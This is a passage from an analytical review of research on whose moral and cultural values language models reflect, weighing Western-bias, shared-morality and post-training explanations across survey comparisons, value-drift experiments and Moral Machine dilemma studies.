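Other results in the paper suggest that GPT resembled rich countries in general more than America in particular. A country's similarity to GPT had a correlation of 0.85 with both national income per person and the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Both correlations are stronger than the one with distance from the United States. The correlation with internet use, which should be high if the similarity comes from who is online, was 0.69. Since rich countries also tend to be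 educated and connected, we can't tell from these figures which characteristic matters.

GPT was also unlike any nation in some ways. Atari and colleagues reduced the 262 variables to fewer dimensions. On the two that captured the most variation, GPT was again near the WEIRD countries, but on the third and fourth it was an outlier. Atari and colleagues suggest that companies' efforts to prevent harmful answers could make models less like any natural population. This explanation fits the post-training view at least as well as their own.

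The survey's moral section has only 19 items, at most 7% of the 262 variables, and the rest cover subjects such as trust, happiness, politics and the economy. GPT could therefore resemble Americans overall without resembling them on abortion or divorce. The researchers also analyzed six groups of questions separately and found GPT especially close to WEIRD populations on political attitudes, but the moral section was not one of the six.

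Two further tests used tasks from psychology. In one, GPT chose which two of three things belong together. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", for example, people can pair hair with beard because they belong to the same category, or hair with shampoo because one is used on the other. People in WEIRD societies are more likely to pair by category. Among 31 human populations, GPT's choices were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the other test, GPT described how an average person would complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly gave personal traits, as WEIRD people do, instead of family and social roles. These results show that the resemblance extends beyond opinions, though neither task requires a moral judgment.

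### What changed in GPT-3's summaries

Johnson and colleagues looked for American values in a different way, by asking GPT-3 to summarize texts with a clear moral or political position, often one unpopular in the United States. A good summary keeps the author's position, so any change should reveal something about the model. The seven researchers chose texts mainly from countries they knew and languages they spoke, and ran each test three to five times.

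In almost every set of runs, at least one summary changed the source text's position. GPT-3 turned a section of Australia's firearms law into a warning about lost liberties. It summarized Angela Merkel's 2015 defense of admitting refugees as a call to limit immigration. It summarized a French state report on secularism as an attack on Muslims and on freedom, and its summary of a United Nations text on women's reproductive choices leaned against abortion. But GPT-3 preserved the message of a speech by Tarana Burke, the founder of the #MeToo movement, and did best on a UNESCO text about AI and the climate.

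The American explanation fits the firearms example well, since 69.5% of Americans in the World Values Survey chose freedom over security, compared with 51.2% of Australians. It fits the abortion example less well because, as Johnson and colleagues note, 61.8% of Americans chose one of the five least accepting answers, but people in many other countries, such as China and Nigeria, are far more opposed. A summary that turns against abortion therefore moves toward views held in much of the world, not only in America.

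Some changes may be errors. When the researchers asked in French about a passage from Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*, GPT-3's output described it as an incitement to rape, and the answer changed greatly with the gender of the child in the prompt. These results are hard to attribute to American values. The researchers also chose the texts and judged the changes themselves, and they did not systematically check whether the summaries matched another country's values better. With so few runs, the study provides examples of drift but no reliable estimate of its frequency or direction.

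Johnson later reexamined the data and rewrote the paper. The new version appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics* in March 2026 with a more cautious subtitle, "Exploratory Evidence of Cultural Value Drift in Early GPT-3". Other writers have continued to apply the old results more broadly. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) cites the 2022 version as one of several sources for the claim that models align by default with American and Protestant European norms. MacAndrew's interview with Atari, *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (2026), presents the results of *Which Humans?* as findings about "modern AI systems".

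### Differences within the West and within English

The two papers agree less than their titles suggest. Atari and colleagues treat a model's closeness to Germany or the Netherlands as evidence of WEIRD bias, while Johnson and colleagues treat a summary that shifts from a German or French position toward an American one as evidence of an American accent. When Americans and Europeans disagree on a question, a model can't both stay close to the European position and shift toward the American one. Americans, for instance, are more religious than most Western Europeans and less accepting of homosexuality than Swedes or Germans.

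The language of a text does not reveal where its author lives. About 1.35 billion people speak English, according to the figures Johnson and colleagues cite, but only some 400 million, about 5% of the world's population, speak it as a first language. Many of the others live in countries such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines, and what they write in English counts as English text in a corpus. They may be better educated and more cosmopolitan than their neighbors, and nobody knows how much of the text is theirs. Still, the fact that 67% of a corpus is in English does not mean that 67% of the opinions in it are Western. Machine-translated corpora cause the opposite error, because content from English pages is counted as text in other languages.

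The closest countries aren't all English-speaking either. GPT resembled Uruguay in *Which Humans?*, and in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), Chile was among the countries that newer models matched best, along with the United States and Canada. Wealth, education or secular attitudes may therefore explain some of what researchers attribute to English.

### Which Americans and which Europeans

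A model may also resemble some people within a country much more than others. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, tested this with 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. They gave nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs the questions without a persona and recorded the probability of each answer option. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. For a question with N ordered options, the match is

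match = 1 − (distance between the two sets of answers) / (N − 1).

The distance is the smallest total movement that turns one set of answers into the other, counting both the share of answers moved and the number of steps they move. A match of 1 means the two sets are identical. The table gives the average match for davinci, an OpenAI model with pretraining only, and text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model with post-training.

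| Group of Americans | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

Models that had only been pretrained were closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to liberal, wealthy, well-educated and less religious people. Santurkar and colleagues found this profile similar to that of the InstructGPT raters, but warned that the similarity doesn't prove the raters caused the difference, because OpenAI had not published who rated answers for its commercial models. AI21's post-trained model behaved much like the models without post-training.

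The table also shows that text-davinci-003 was further from all five groups, including liberals, than davinci was. One reason is that text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of the probability on a single option, whereas liberals disagree with each other. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. Its opinions also varied by topic, and on religion they were closer to those of conservatives. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any of the nine models was.

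The earlier models may appear close to poorer Americans partly because of how closeness is measured. A model that has learned nothing about a question with four options might give each a probability of 25%. Its match would be 0.95 with a group whose answers split 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, but only 0.70 with a group whose answers split 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. The model would appear to share the first group's opinions only because that group is more evenly divided.

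Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, reports a result that seems to contradict the idea that raters pass on their opinions, but the same problem may affect it. The study tested seven open reward models, which developers train to predict which answers raters will prefer and then use to train chatbots. If raters' opinions carried over, reward models should favor the views of young graduates. Instead, they best matched less-educated people from the American South, and people with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high. The order of the groups was fairly consistent across the seven models. However, Elle converted the rewards into probabilities over the answer options, so a model with weak preferences would again appear closer to groups whose members disagree with each other.

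Newer models still lean liberal on the American questions. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, had a match of 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans, a modest gap of 0.047.

The newest follow-up compares people both within and between countries. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used the European Social Survey of 2023–24, with 50,116 respondents from 29 European countries and Israel. They asked ten models the questions in English, 20 times each, and took each model's most common answer. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large. For each respondent and question, the score was

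score = 1 − |respondent's answer − model's answer| / (number of options).

The models were closer to people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs, and less close to religious people, especially Muslims. Protestants scored 0.051 higher for closeness to the models than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, which is about half a point on a question with ten options. The gap between the people most and least comfortable with their household income was 0.039, or about 0.4 points. But people living on farms or in the countryside scored higher than people in big cities, and people who spend little or no time online scored above average, which doesn't fit the picture of a cosmopolitan elite.

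The gap between countries was larger than any of these. Swedes scored highest and Bulgarians lowest, 0.090 apart. The differences between countries hardly changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents to give each country a similar social makeup, which tested whether Sweden led because it has a larger share of educated, prosperous and secular people. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.032 to 0.029. A Swede and a Bulgarian with the same education, income and religion would therefore still tend to differ in how closely the models match them.

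The choice of questions affects these results. Wightman and colleagues compared the models only on questions that all ten had answered. This excluded eight questions, most of them on controversial topics or specific institutions. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples may explain the lower scores of religious people, because most models either refuse to answer them or support equal rights.

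On 21 questions about Schwartz's broad values, country mattered much less for most of the models. For the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium 3.5, country explained far less of the difference between individuals than social characteristics did. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers on practical issues may partly reflect a country's political climate and media, and that two people can look alike on abstract values even if they disagree about what to do.

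## The view that post-training gives models a morality of their own

Some of the evidence for the Western view, such as GPT's outlying scores in *Which Humans?* and text-davinci-003's distance from both liberals and conservatives, also suggests that models fit no population well. According to the post-training view, this happens because companies train their models toward similar ideals, such as being helpful, harmless and fair, which leads the models to agree with each other more than with any population.

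This view is a claim about both what the models' values are and where they came from. The evidence on their origin is stronger.

### Ten models and 47 Americans

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report almost perfect agreement between models. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, 600 each on work, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics. For each request, GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one for each of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers arranged these actions into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options expressing different values.

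In one request, a separated parent complains that their three-year-old's father is taking the boy to his new partner's house without discussing it first, although the two had agreed to do so. The parent can insist on being consulted about all such plans, propose a meeting to clarify the agreement, focus on how much the boy will enjoy the day, or remind the father of the family's traditions.

Huang and colleagues put the questions to five American models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick) and five Chinese ones (Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Seed 1.6 and GLM-4.5), all from 2024 or 2025. They also recruited 55 people and kept the 47 who passed at least three of five attention checks. For each model and person, they calculated how often the answers expressed each value, then correlated the resulting profiles of ten percentages.

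| Profiles compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Any two models | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Any two people | −0.79 to 0.98 |
| The average model and the average person | 0.99 |

Chinese and American models were as similar to each other as models from the same country. Huang and colleagues conclude that current training gives models a similar moral profile that is insensitive to culture.

The last row of the table is a problem for the post-training view. If models had a morality of their own, their average profile should differ from people's, but it has almost the same order of priorities. The profiles differ in strength, which a correlation doesn't measure. Models chose their favored values more consistently than people did, much as they exaggerate human preferences in some other dilemmas.

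The average person in this study is also an American, because Huang and colleagues accepted only people born and living in the United States, to keep cultural differences out of the comparison. The correlation of 0.99 therefore fits the Western view, but it also fits the shared-morality view, since Schwartz and Bardi found a similar ranking of values in most countries. The study would have needed participants from other countries to show whether the models match Americans better than they match Nigerians or Indonesians.

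Some of the variation between people is noise. Each person answered about 107 questions, while each model answered all 15,000 in five wordings, except for Grok 4, which answered a tenth of them. A given value appears in four of every ten questions, so a person sees it about 43 times. Someone who picks it a quarter of those times will choose it about 11 times, with a standard deviation of 2.8 from chance. As a share of the 107 answers, that is 2.6 percentage points. For a model, the same calculation gives about 0.2 points.

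To see how much this matters, suppose that everyone had exactly the same priorities and that the true percentages for the ten values had a standard deviation of 4 points. The measured profiles of two people would then have an average correlation of roughly

4² / (4² + 2.6²) = 0.70,

and those of two models would have one above 0.99. Chance could therefore produce much of the contrast between models and people even if nobody's priorities differed. It would hardly ever produce a correlation of −0.79, so some participants probably did have opposed priorities. But people were also inconsistent. When a question appeared a second time with its options in a new order, they chose the same action only 69.4% of the time. Scoring each model on 107 randomly chosen questions would make the comparison fairer.

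Another weakness is that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, two of the ten models tested, wrote all the options. Huang and colleagues checked four models and found that none systematically preferred the actions written by either one. But this check can't detect a bias that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 share. If both present benevolence as sensible advice and power as a bossy demand, almost any adviser will choose benevolence. In the example above, proposing a meeting is probably better advice than insisting on being consulted, whatever one's values. Models and people may have agreed partly because some options were better advice.

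Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, avoided this problem by using the two courses of action that people on Reddit were already weighing. They gave 5,728 of these dilemmas to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models favored exploration and personal growth over kindness and connection, whether the dilemma came from a forum about careers, a forum about friendship, or a forum for asking men or women for advice. This supports the claim that models from different companies share priorities. But no people answered the same dilemmas, so we can't tell whether human advisers would have agreed with one another less, or whether they would have favored connection.

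### Comparing models with whole populations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, made the comparison with other countries that Huang and colleagues could not. They asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey and decided, for each question, which of Schwartz's ten values an answer counted for or against. This let them place the models and about 95,000 survey respondents in the same space, with one dimension for each value.

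Each model answered every question in 625 imagined situations, which covered every combination of four features (economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy) at five levels each (5⁴ = 625). Each model is therefore represented by a set of points in the ten-dimensional space, as is each country, whose points are its respondents.

They measured the gap between two clouds with the *2-Wasserstein distance*, which reflects how far the points of one cloud would have to move to turn it into the other. If both clouds follow a bell curve, the square of this distance is the sum of two parts:

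W² = (shift between the means)² + (difference in spread).

With only one value, the difference in spread is the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose a country's respondents have a mean of 0.50 on benevolence and a standard deviation of 0.20, while a model has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The means differ by 0.30 and the standard deviations by 0.10, so W² = 0.30² + 0.10² = 0.10. W is then about 0.32, and the shift accounts for 90% of W².

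With ten values, the shift combines the differences between all ten pairs of means. The difference in spread becomes

Tr(Σ_m + Σ_h − 2(Σ_m^½ Σ_h Σ_m^½)^½),

where Σ_m and Σ_h are the covariance matrices of the model and the human group. These matrices record how much each value varies and which values rise and fall together. Tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

The largest distance between any two countries is 0.484, and most models were further than that from even their closest country. The difference between the means accounted for about 91.9% of the squared distance. Zhang and colleagues also describe the models' clouds as narrower than any country's, though their figures support this for only 11 of the 21 models they examined in detail. They call this pattern of distance and narrowness "value crystallization", meaning that training has condensed varied human values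 into a small core outside the range of human populations.

Even for those 11, the two kinds of spread aren't comparable. A country's spread comes from many people who each gave one interview, while a model's comes from one system that answered the same questions in 625 situations. One person interviewed 625 times would probably also give less varied answers than a whole nation. A narrow spread therefore doesn't show that a model's values are unlike a person's. It would still be a serious fault in a model that researchers used as a substitute for a sample of people, which Zhang and colleagues warn against. It also means that millions of people who consult the same model get less varied advice than they would from millions of friends.

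The shift between the means is better evidence, but it has a similar problem. Averaging a country's respondents cancels out most of their differences, so countries lie much closer together than individual people do. Zhang and colleagues give 0.527 as the average distance for people, which is more than the gap between the two most different countries. A typical individual would therefore also look unlike most national averages, so it makes more sense to compare a model with a typical individual than with a country. The table shows how far some of the models were from the global human average.

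| Model | Distance from the global human average | Compared with the average for people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 | +186% |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | +85% |
| GPT-4o | 0.952 | +81% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.920 | +75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 | +15% |
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.536 | +2% |
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 | −22% |

Most of these models have unusual profiles by this measure. But their distances from the human average vary greatly, and two of the Chinese models, Doubao and Hunyuan, are about as close to it as a typical person is, or closer. These results are much less uniform than the correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 that Huang and colleagues found.

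The two studies even reach different conclusions about what the models value. On a standard questionnaire for Schwartz's values, the models in *Knowing But Not Doing* put self-direction, universalism and benevolence first. They gave low priority to power and to stimulation, the desire for novelty and excitement. Zhang and colleagues found that most leading models, including GPT-4o, were closest to a type of respondent who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction, and who makes up about a tenth of the survey sample. In their results, stimulation was the most prominent of the ten values for GPT-4o, which both studies tested. The World Values Survey was not designed to measure Schwartz's values, so this result depends heavily on how the researchers matched survey questions to values. Until the two methods agree, it is hard to say which values the models are supposed to have in common.

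Zhang and colleagues also give two different causes for the pattern. They first call it a direct result of companies constraining models to be stable and controllable tools. Later they call it a byproduct of pretraining, during which a model processes far more text than it can memorize and has to condense it into general rules. Only the first supports the post-training view. To decide between them, we need to compare the same models before and after post-training.

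### Values before and after post-training

Zhang and colleagues made some of these comparisons themselves and found that post-training narrowed the clouds of the Bloom, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models and moved their centers. The direction depended on the developer. Early Llama models moved in a direction well away from the human average, while Qwen models moved almost straight toward it. This is evidence that post-training changes values, but not that all companies train toward one ideal.

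Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested nine open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at different stages of training. For each of 245 survey questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology, they compared the probabilities that a model gave the possible answers with the answers of people in the United States, Germany, Australia, Brazil, China, Jordan and Nigeria. The table shows how much more a model agreed with Americans than with people in three of the other countries, in percentage points. A negative number means that it agreed with Americans less.

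| Agreement with Americans compared with | Llama 2 (pretraining only) | Llama 2 Chat (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Jordanians | +0.3 | +4.5 |
| Chinese | +1.4 | +3.1 |
| Nigerians | −2.5 | +3.5 |

The other post-trained models moved in the same direction. Before post-training, all the models agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, and afterwards all agreed more with Americans. Agreement with Germans and Australians did not change significantly relative to agreement with Americans. The shifts are only a few points, and the models are small and old. But the shifts are hard to explain by pretraining text, because each comparison starts from the same pretrained model.

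This is good evidence that post-training matters, but it is also evidence for the Western view. The ideals that moved these models away from Nigerian opinion moved them toward American opinion, not toward views that no population holds.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, traced the change within post-training. They trained four pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on examples of good answers from one of two popular collections, WildChat (real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5) or Alpaca (machine-written instructions and answers). At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions across 11 topics (for example, "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?") and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic.

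The models' positions changed early in training and depended on the training examples. Training on WildChat raised the probability that a small Llama model would give a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca left the probability of a neutral answer almost unchanged and raised that of a supportive answer by 0.15. Both results match the training data, in which 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use these collections mainly to teach models to follow instructions, and no one assembled them to teach a position on immigration.

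Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models to prefer some answers over others, the stage that companies describe as aligning a model with human preferences. Training on two standard preference datasets changed the models' positions little. The better and worse answers in those datasets differed mostly in style, length and tone, and rarely in position. When the researchers built pairs of answers that took opposite positions, some training methods did shift the models, most easily in the direction they already leaned.

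In a controlled experiment reported in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one side of six cultural contrasts, such as individualism versus collectivism. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the researchers had left out of the training. This happened for both sides of every contrast, even where a model had first leaned the other way. As training continued, the models also became worse at taking the opposite side when instructed to. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that companies don't normally train on such one-sided data, so the experiment shows what post-training can do rather than what it has done to commercial models.

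Post-training can change a model's moral answers without anyone intending it. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, took a Llama 3.1 model that had received extra training in compassion and trained copies of it on either general helpfulness or programming. On English questions about the treatment of animals, the copies trained on programming scored 32 percentage points higher than those trained on helpfulness, and on questions in other languages they scored 26 points higher. The helpfulness training had weakened the model's concern for animals, even though its examples did not mention them.

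### Why models from rival companies might agree

If post-training sets a model's positions, similar post-training could explain why models from rival companies give similar answers. The companies may have similar ideals but may also be copying one another. Three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied were trained on preferences from GPT-4 rather than from people. A model trained on WildChat learns from GPT-3.5's answers and picks up its tendency to stay neutral.

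Values can spread in this way even through text that doesn't discuss them. Liu and colleagues trained models to side with one group of Americans, for example Democrats, and then had them produce training material for smaller models. The material contained no explicit opinion questions, but the smaller models still acquired the preference. If this also happens with commercial models, a company could pass its values on to competitors who train on its models' output. Agreement between their models would then not show that the companies had arrived at the same values independently.

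Pretraining could also contribute to the agreement, because companies train on much of the same web text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of 14 models as they processed moral scenarios and Reddit posts. Models with pretraining alone already distinguished concerns such as care, loyalty and authority in ways that matched human labels, and post-training changed only parts of this structure. This result limits the post-training view but does not contradict it, because a model can distinguish loyalty from care without favoring either.

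*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) challenges this view more directly. It examined reward models, which companies use in post-training to predict raters' preferences. Those built on Llama favored words related to agency, such as achievement and independence, while those built on Gemma favored words related to communion, such as warmth and care. The difference remained when the researchers trained both in the same way on the same preference data, and they traced it to the pretrained models. Two companies with the same ideals could therefore still produce models with different values.

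Ryan and colleagues' finding about another reward model supports the same conclusion. Its ranking of countries closely matched Americans' opinions of those countries (a correlation of 0.93 with a 2017 Gallup poll). But the chat model trained with it kept a ranking similar to its pretrained model's, probably because the training included few questions about countries. Post-training appears to have the most effect on subjects that its examples cover. Companies take great care over topics such as violence, prejudice and sex, so post-training may shape their models' positions on these more than on less sensitive matters.

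### Greater uniformity on agreed norms

If post-training gives models a morality of their own, their answers on items such as bribery should be more uniform than those of any public. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) reports results of this kind, though for forecasts rather than default judgments. Ziaei gave models short descriptions of World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries and asked the models to answer six of the survey's questions as those people.

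Before post-training, Llama 3.1 70B's answers had 1.22 times the spread of the real ones. After the first stage of post-training, which trains the model on example answers, the ratio was 0.59. It fell further for non-WEIRD countries (from 1.22 to 0.43) than for WEIRD ones (from 1.21 to 0.81), and later stages did little to restore it. However, the pretrained model's predictions missed the real answers by more on average, so some of its wide spread may have been error, and it did not necessarily represent diverse opinions better.

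One of the questions is whether a man can justifiably beat his wife. GPT-4o gave the lowest possible rating for every respondent in every country. Most people in most countries would agree with that rating, but the real average in Kenya was 3.44 on the scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4o may have been able to predict that some Kenyans would give higher ratings, but been kept by its post-training from giving them, even when answering as someone else. If so, post-training made the model apply a widely shared norm without exception.

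### What the companies say they want

Companies have published some of the ideals they train their models toward. In January 2026, Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models, which describes how they should behave and why. Under the constitution, Claude should, as a strong default, respect basic norms that most people agree on, such as opposing murder, lying and torture and supporting fairness and keeping commitments. If Claude's reasoning leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with them, Claude should suspect that the reasoning has gone wrong. On divisive political and social questions, it should normally give balanced information and not volunteer an opinion.

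OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, takes a similar approach. Under the February 2025 version, the models should answer most moral questions by describing the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. The exception is violations of fundamental human rights, which the models should clearly call wrong.

Both documents prescribe roughly the behavior that the shared-morality view predicts: firm judgments where nearly everyone agrees and restraint where people differ. Such behavior may therefore come from the company's choices rather than from the model's pretraining text. But the published ideals are only targets, and *Value Drifts* shows that a model can also pick up positions from examples its developers collected for other reasons.

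It is harder to decide which questions belong in which group. If public opinion is the standard, homosexuality is a contested subject and a model should describe both sides. People who regard equal treatment of gay people as a fundamental right will want the model to defend it. No survey can settle this, because the disagreement is partly about whether the majority's opinion should count. An American company that sorts these questions as educated Americans would will produce a model with Western views on some contested questions, even if the company intends to follow only norms that everyone shares.

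### Shared ideals, Western ideals or new ones

The post-training view can end up agreeing with either of its rivals. If companies train their models to follow norms that nearly all cultures accept, the models have a shared morality, acquired in a different way. If the ideals come from Western staff, raters and law, the models have a Western morality, as the shift toward American opinion found by Ryan and colleagues suggests. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two earlier results that could both be true of the same model, which shows how easily the explanations overlap. In one, chat models leaned to the political left while their pretrained versions were comparatively neutral, which points to post-training as the cause. In the other, five GPT models had values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, whichever country the prompt named.

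The post-training view is a real alternative to the other two only if models share positions that no population holds. Huang and colleagues found none, since the models' priorities matched those of average Americans. Zhang and colleagues may have found some, but their method gives a different picture of the same values. Neutrality is a better candidate. Few people asked whether abortion is justifiable would respond with a balanced summary of the arguments, and a model that always does so follows a norm that suits a company with customers on both sides. Another candidate is rigidity, such as refusing to accept exceptions that many people would allow.

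Neither would necessarily last. Dierking and colleagues could train a model toward either side of every cultural contrast they tried, using only a modest set of multiple-choice questions. A company or government with other ideals could do the same with any open model. If one did, the agreement between today's models would be evidence of a few developers' current habits, not of a morality that models inevitably develop.

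## How models answer the Moral Machine dilemmas

The Moral Machine experiment can test whether models are more rigid than people. Researchers have compared models' preferences with people's in direction, in strength, and in how strength varies between countries. People in all the ranked countries share the main directions, so the most informative results are model preferences that are much stronger than people's or go in the opposite direction.

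### Direction and strength

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) described up to 50,000 dilemmas in words to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and asked which outcome was better for autonomous driving. Most of the models spared humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do, but several of GPT-4's preferences were stronger than people's.

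PaLM 2 slightly favored saving smaller groups. When Takemoto asked for its reasons, it often answered that its choice would lead to fewer deaths, even though it had chosen the option with more. It gave the same reason when the two groups were the same size. Its average preference for smaller groups may therefore reflect a failure to follow the scenario rather than an odd moral preference.

In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) extended the comparison to 52 models from 2023 and 2024. The table gives average marginal component effects (AMCEs) for people and for two families of OpenAI models. Some human values appear as ranges because the paper's text rounds them inconsistently.

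| Preference for sparing | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6–0.7 | above 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Legal over illegal crossers | 0.3–0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Women over men | 0.1–0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Fit over less fit people | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

An AMCE of 0.6 means that people spare the humans in about 80% of the dilemmas that set humans against pets, since 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. GPT-4's AMCE is above 0.9, which means it spares the humans in more than 95%. GPT-4o's preference for the young, however, is weaker than people's, with an AMCE of 0.2 compared with 0.49.

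GPT-4 is more decisive than the public as a whole, but perhaps not more decisive than an individual person. If 80% of visitors always saved the humans and 20% always saved the pets, the AMCE would be 0.6 even though every visitor followed a fixed rule. Each set has only two dilemmas per attribute, so the human data can't easily distinguish visitors who disagree with each other from visitors who are each unsure. The difference between GPT-4 and the public would still matter on the road, because a fleet of cars run by one model would make the same choice in every such crash, while the drivers it replaced would choose differently from one another.

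Reversed preferences are harder to explain this way. GPT-4 and GPT-4o slightly favored less fit people over athletes, Gemini models did so more clearly (−0.3), and Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku did so strongly (about −0.5). Bin Ahmad and Takemoto suggest that models with reversed preferences favor groups they treat as vulnerable. The same three Claude models also preferred to save people of low status (−0.3). No ranked country's visitors share that preference on balance, so it supports the post-training view better than the studies of broad values did.

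Models differ on whether to favor pedestrians or passengers, even when they come from the same company. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, strongly favored pedestrians, while the other three Claude models favored passengers. Updates could change preferences just as much. One version of Gemini 1.5 Flash favored passengers (−0.7) and the next favored pedestrians (+0.7). GPT-3.5's preference for people who cross legally fell from 0.7 in March 2023 to about zero in later versions. An update to an existing model probably changes its post-training more than its pretraining, so these swings suggest that post-training affects these preferences, though not that companies were training toward any settled view about pedestrians.

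### Are larger models closer to people?

Bin Ahmad and Takemoto compared whole sets of preferences by treating the nine AMCEs as coordinates and measuring the straight-line distance between each model and the worldwide human average. GPT-4 was closest, at 0.6 to 0.8. The median for commercial models was 0.9, and two small Gemma 2 models were furthest, at about 2.0.

A model that tossed a coin in every dilemma would have nine AMCEs of zero, which would put it about 1.1 from people by the rounded human values above. The median commercial model was therefore only slightly closer to people than a coin, and Claude 3 Opus, at 1.2, was further away. A model with strong preferences can be further from people than a coin because its distance grows with each human preference it reverses or exaggerates.

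Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, repeated the test with 75 model configurations, most of them released in 2024 and 2025. Distance D fell with the number of parameters S, the adjustable numbers inside a model, roughly as

D ∝ S^(−0.10).

A model ten times as large is therefore about 21% closer to people's judgments (10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79). If a model with 10 billion parameters is at a distance of 1.2, the formula predicts 0.95 for one with 100 billion. Size accounted for about half of the variation in distance. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people's judgments, especially small models. Release date made no difference after accounting for size.

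Larger models' answers come closer to the worldwide human average, probably in part because larger models read the dilemmas better. Small models often get the plainest choices wrong, and Gemma 2's two smaller versions favored saving fewer people. The rest of the trend isn't clear support for the shared-morality view, because Takemoto leaves open whether larger models are approaching a universal moral profile or are merely more consistent. The comparison also uses a single worldwide average, so it can't show whether larger models are approaching some countries' answers more than others'.

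### Nineteen models in 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested 19 models, from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini, in 107 languages. They wrote 460 dilemmas in English, translated them with Google Translate and presented each one with its two options in both orders. The resulting dataset is called MultiTP. For six attributes, Jin and colleagues recorded how often a model spared humans, the larger group, the young, women, the fit and people of high status. The *misalignment score* is the distance between these six shares and the human ones:

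misalignment = √[Σ (model's share − human share)²].

It ranges from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. The example below uses the average shares for Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta. The human shares are approximate, converted from the worldwide AMCEs.

| Spared | People | Llama 3.1 70B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.80 | 0.871 | 0.005 |
| Larger group | 0.80 | 0.804 | 0.000 |
| Young | 0.75 | 0.763 | 0.000 |
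| High status | 0.65 | 0.657 | 0.000 |
| Fit | 0.60 | 0.702 | 0.010 |
| Women | 0.55 | 0.846 | 0.088 |

The squared differences add up to 0.103, and the square root is 0.32. Nearly all of the difference comes from gender, because the model saves women far more often than people do. The model's published score is higher, at 0.55, because Jin and colleagues calculated a distance for each language and then averaged the distances, so errors in opposite directions didn't cancel out.

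Only three models, all from the Llama 3 and 3.1 series, scored below 0.6. GPT-4 scored 0.81, and GPT-4o mini had the worst score, 1.45. The models furthest from people tended to have extreme preferences. A model's treatment of gender correlated most strongly with its overall score (0.87).

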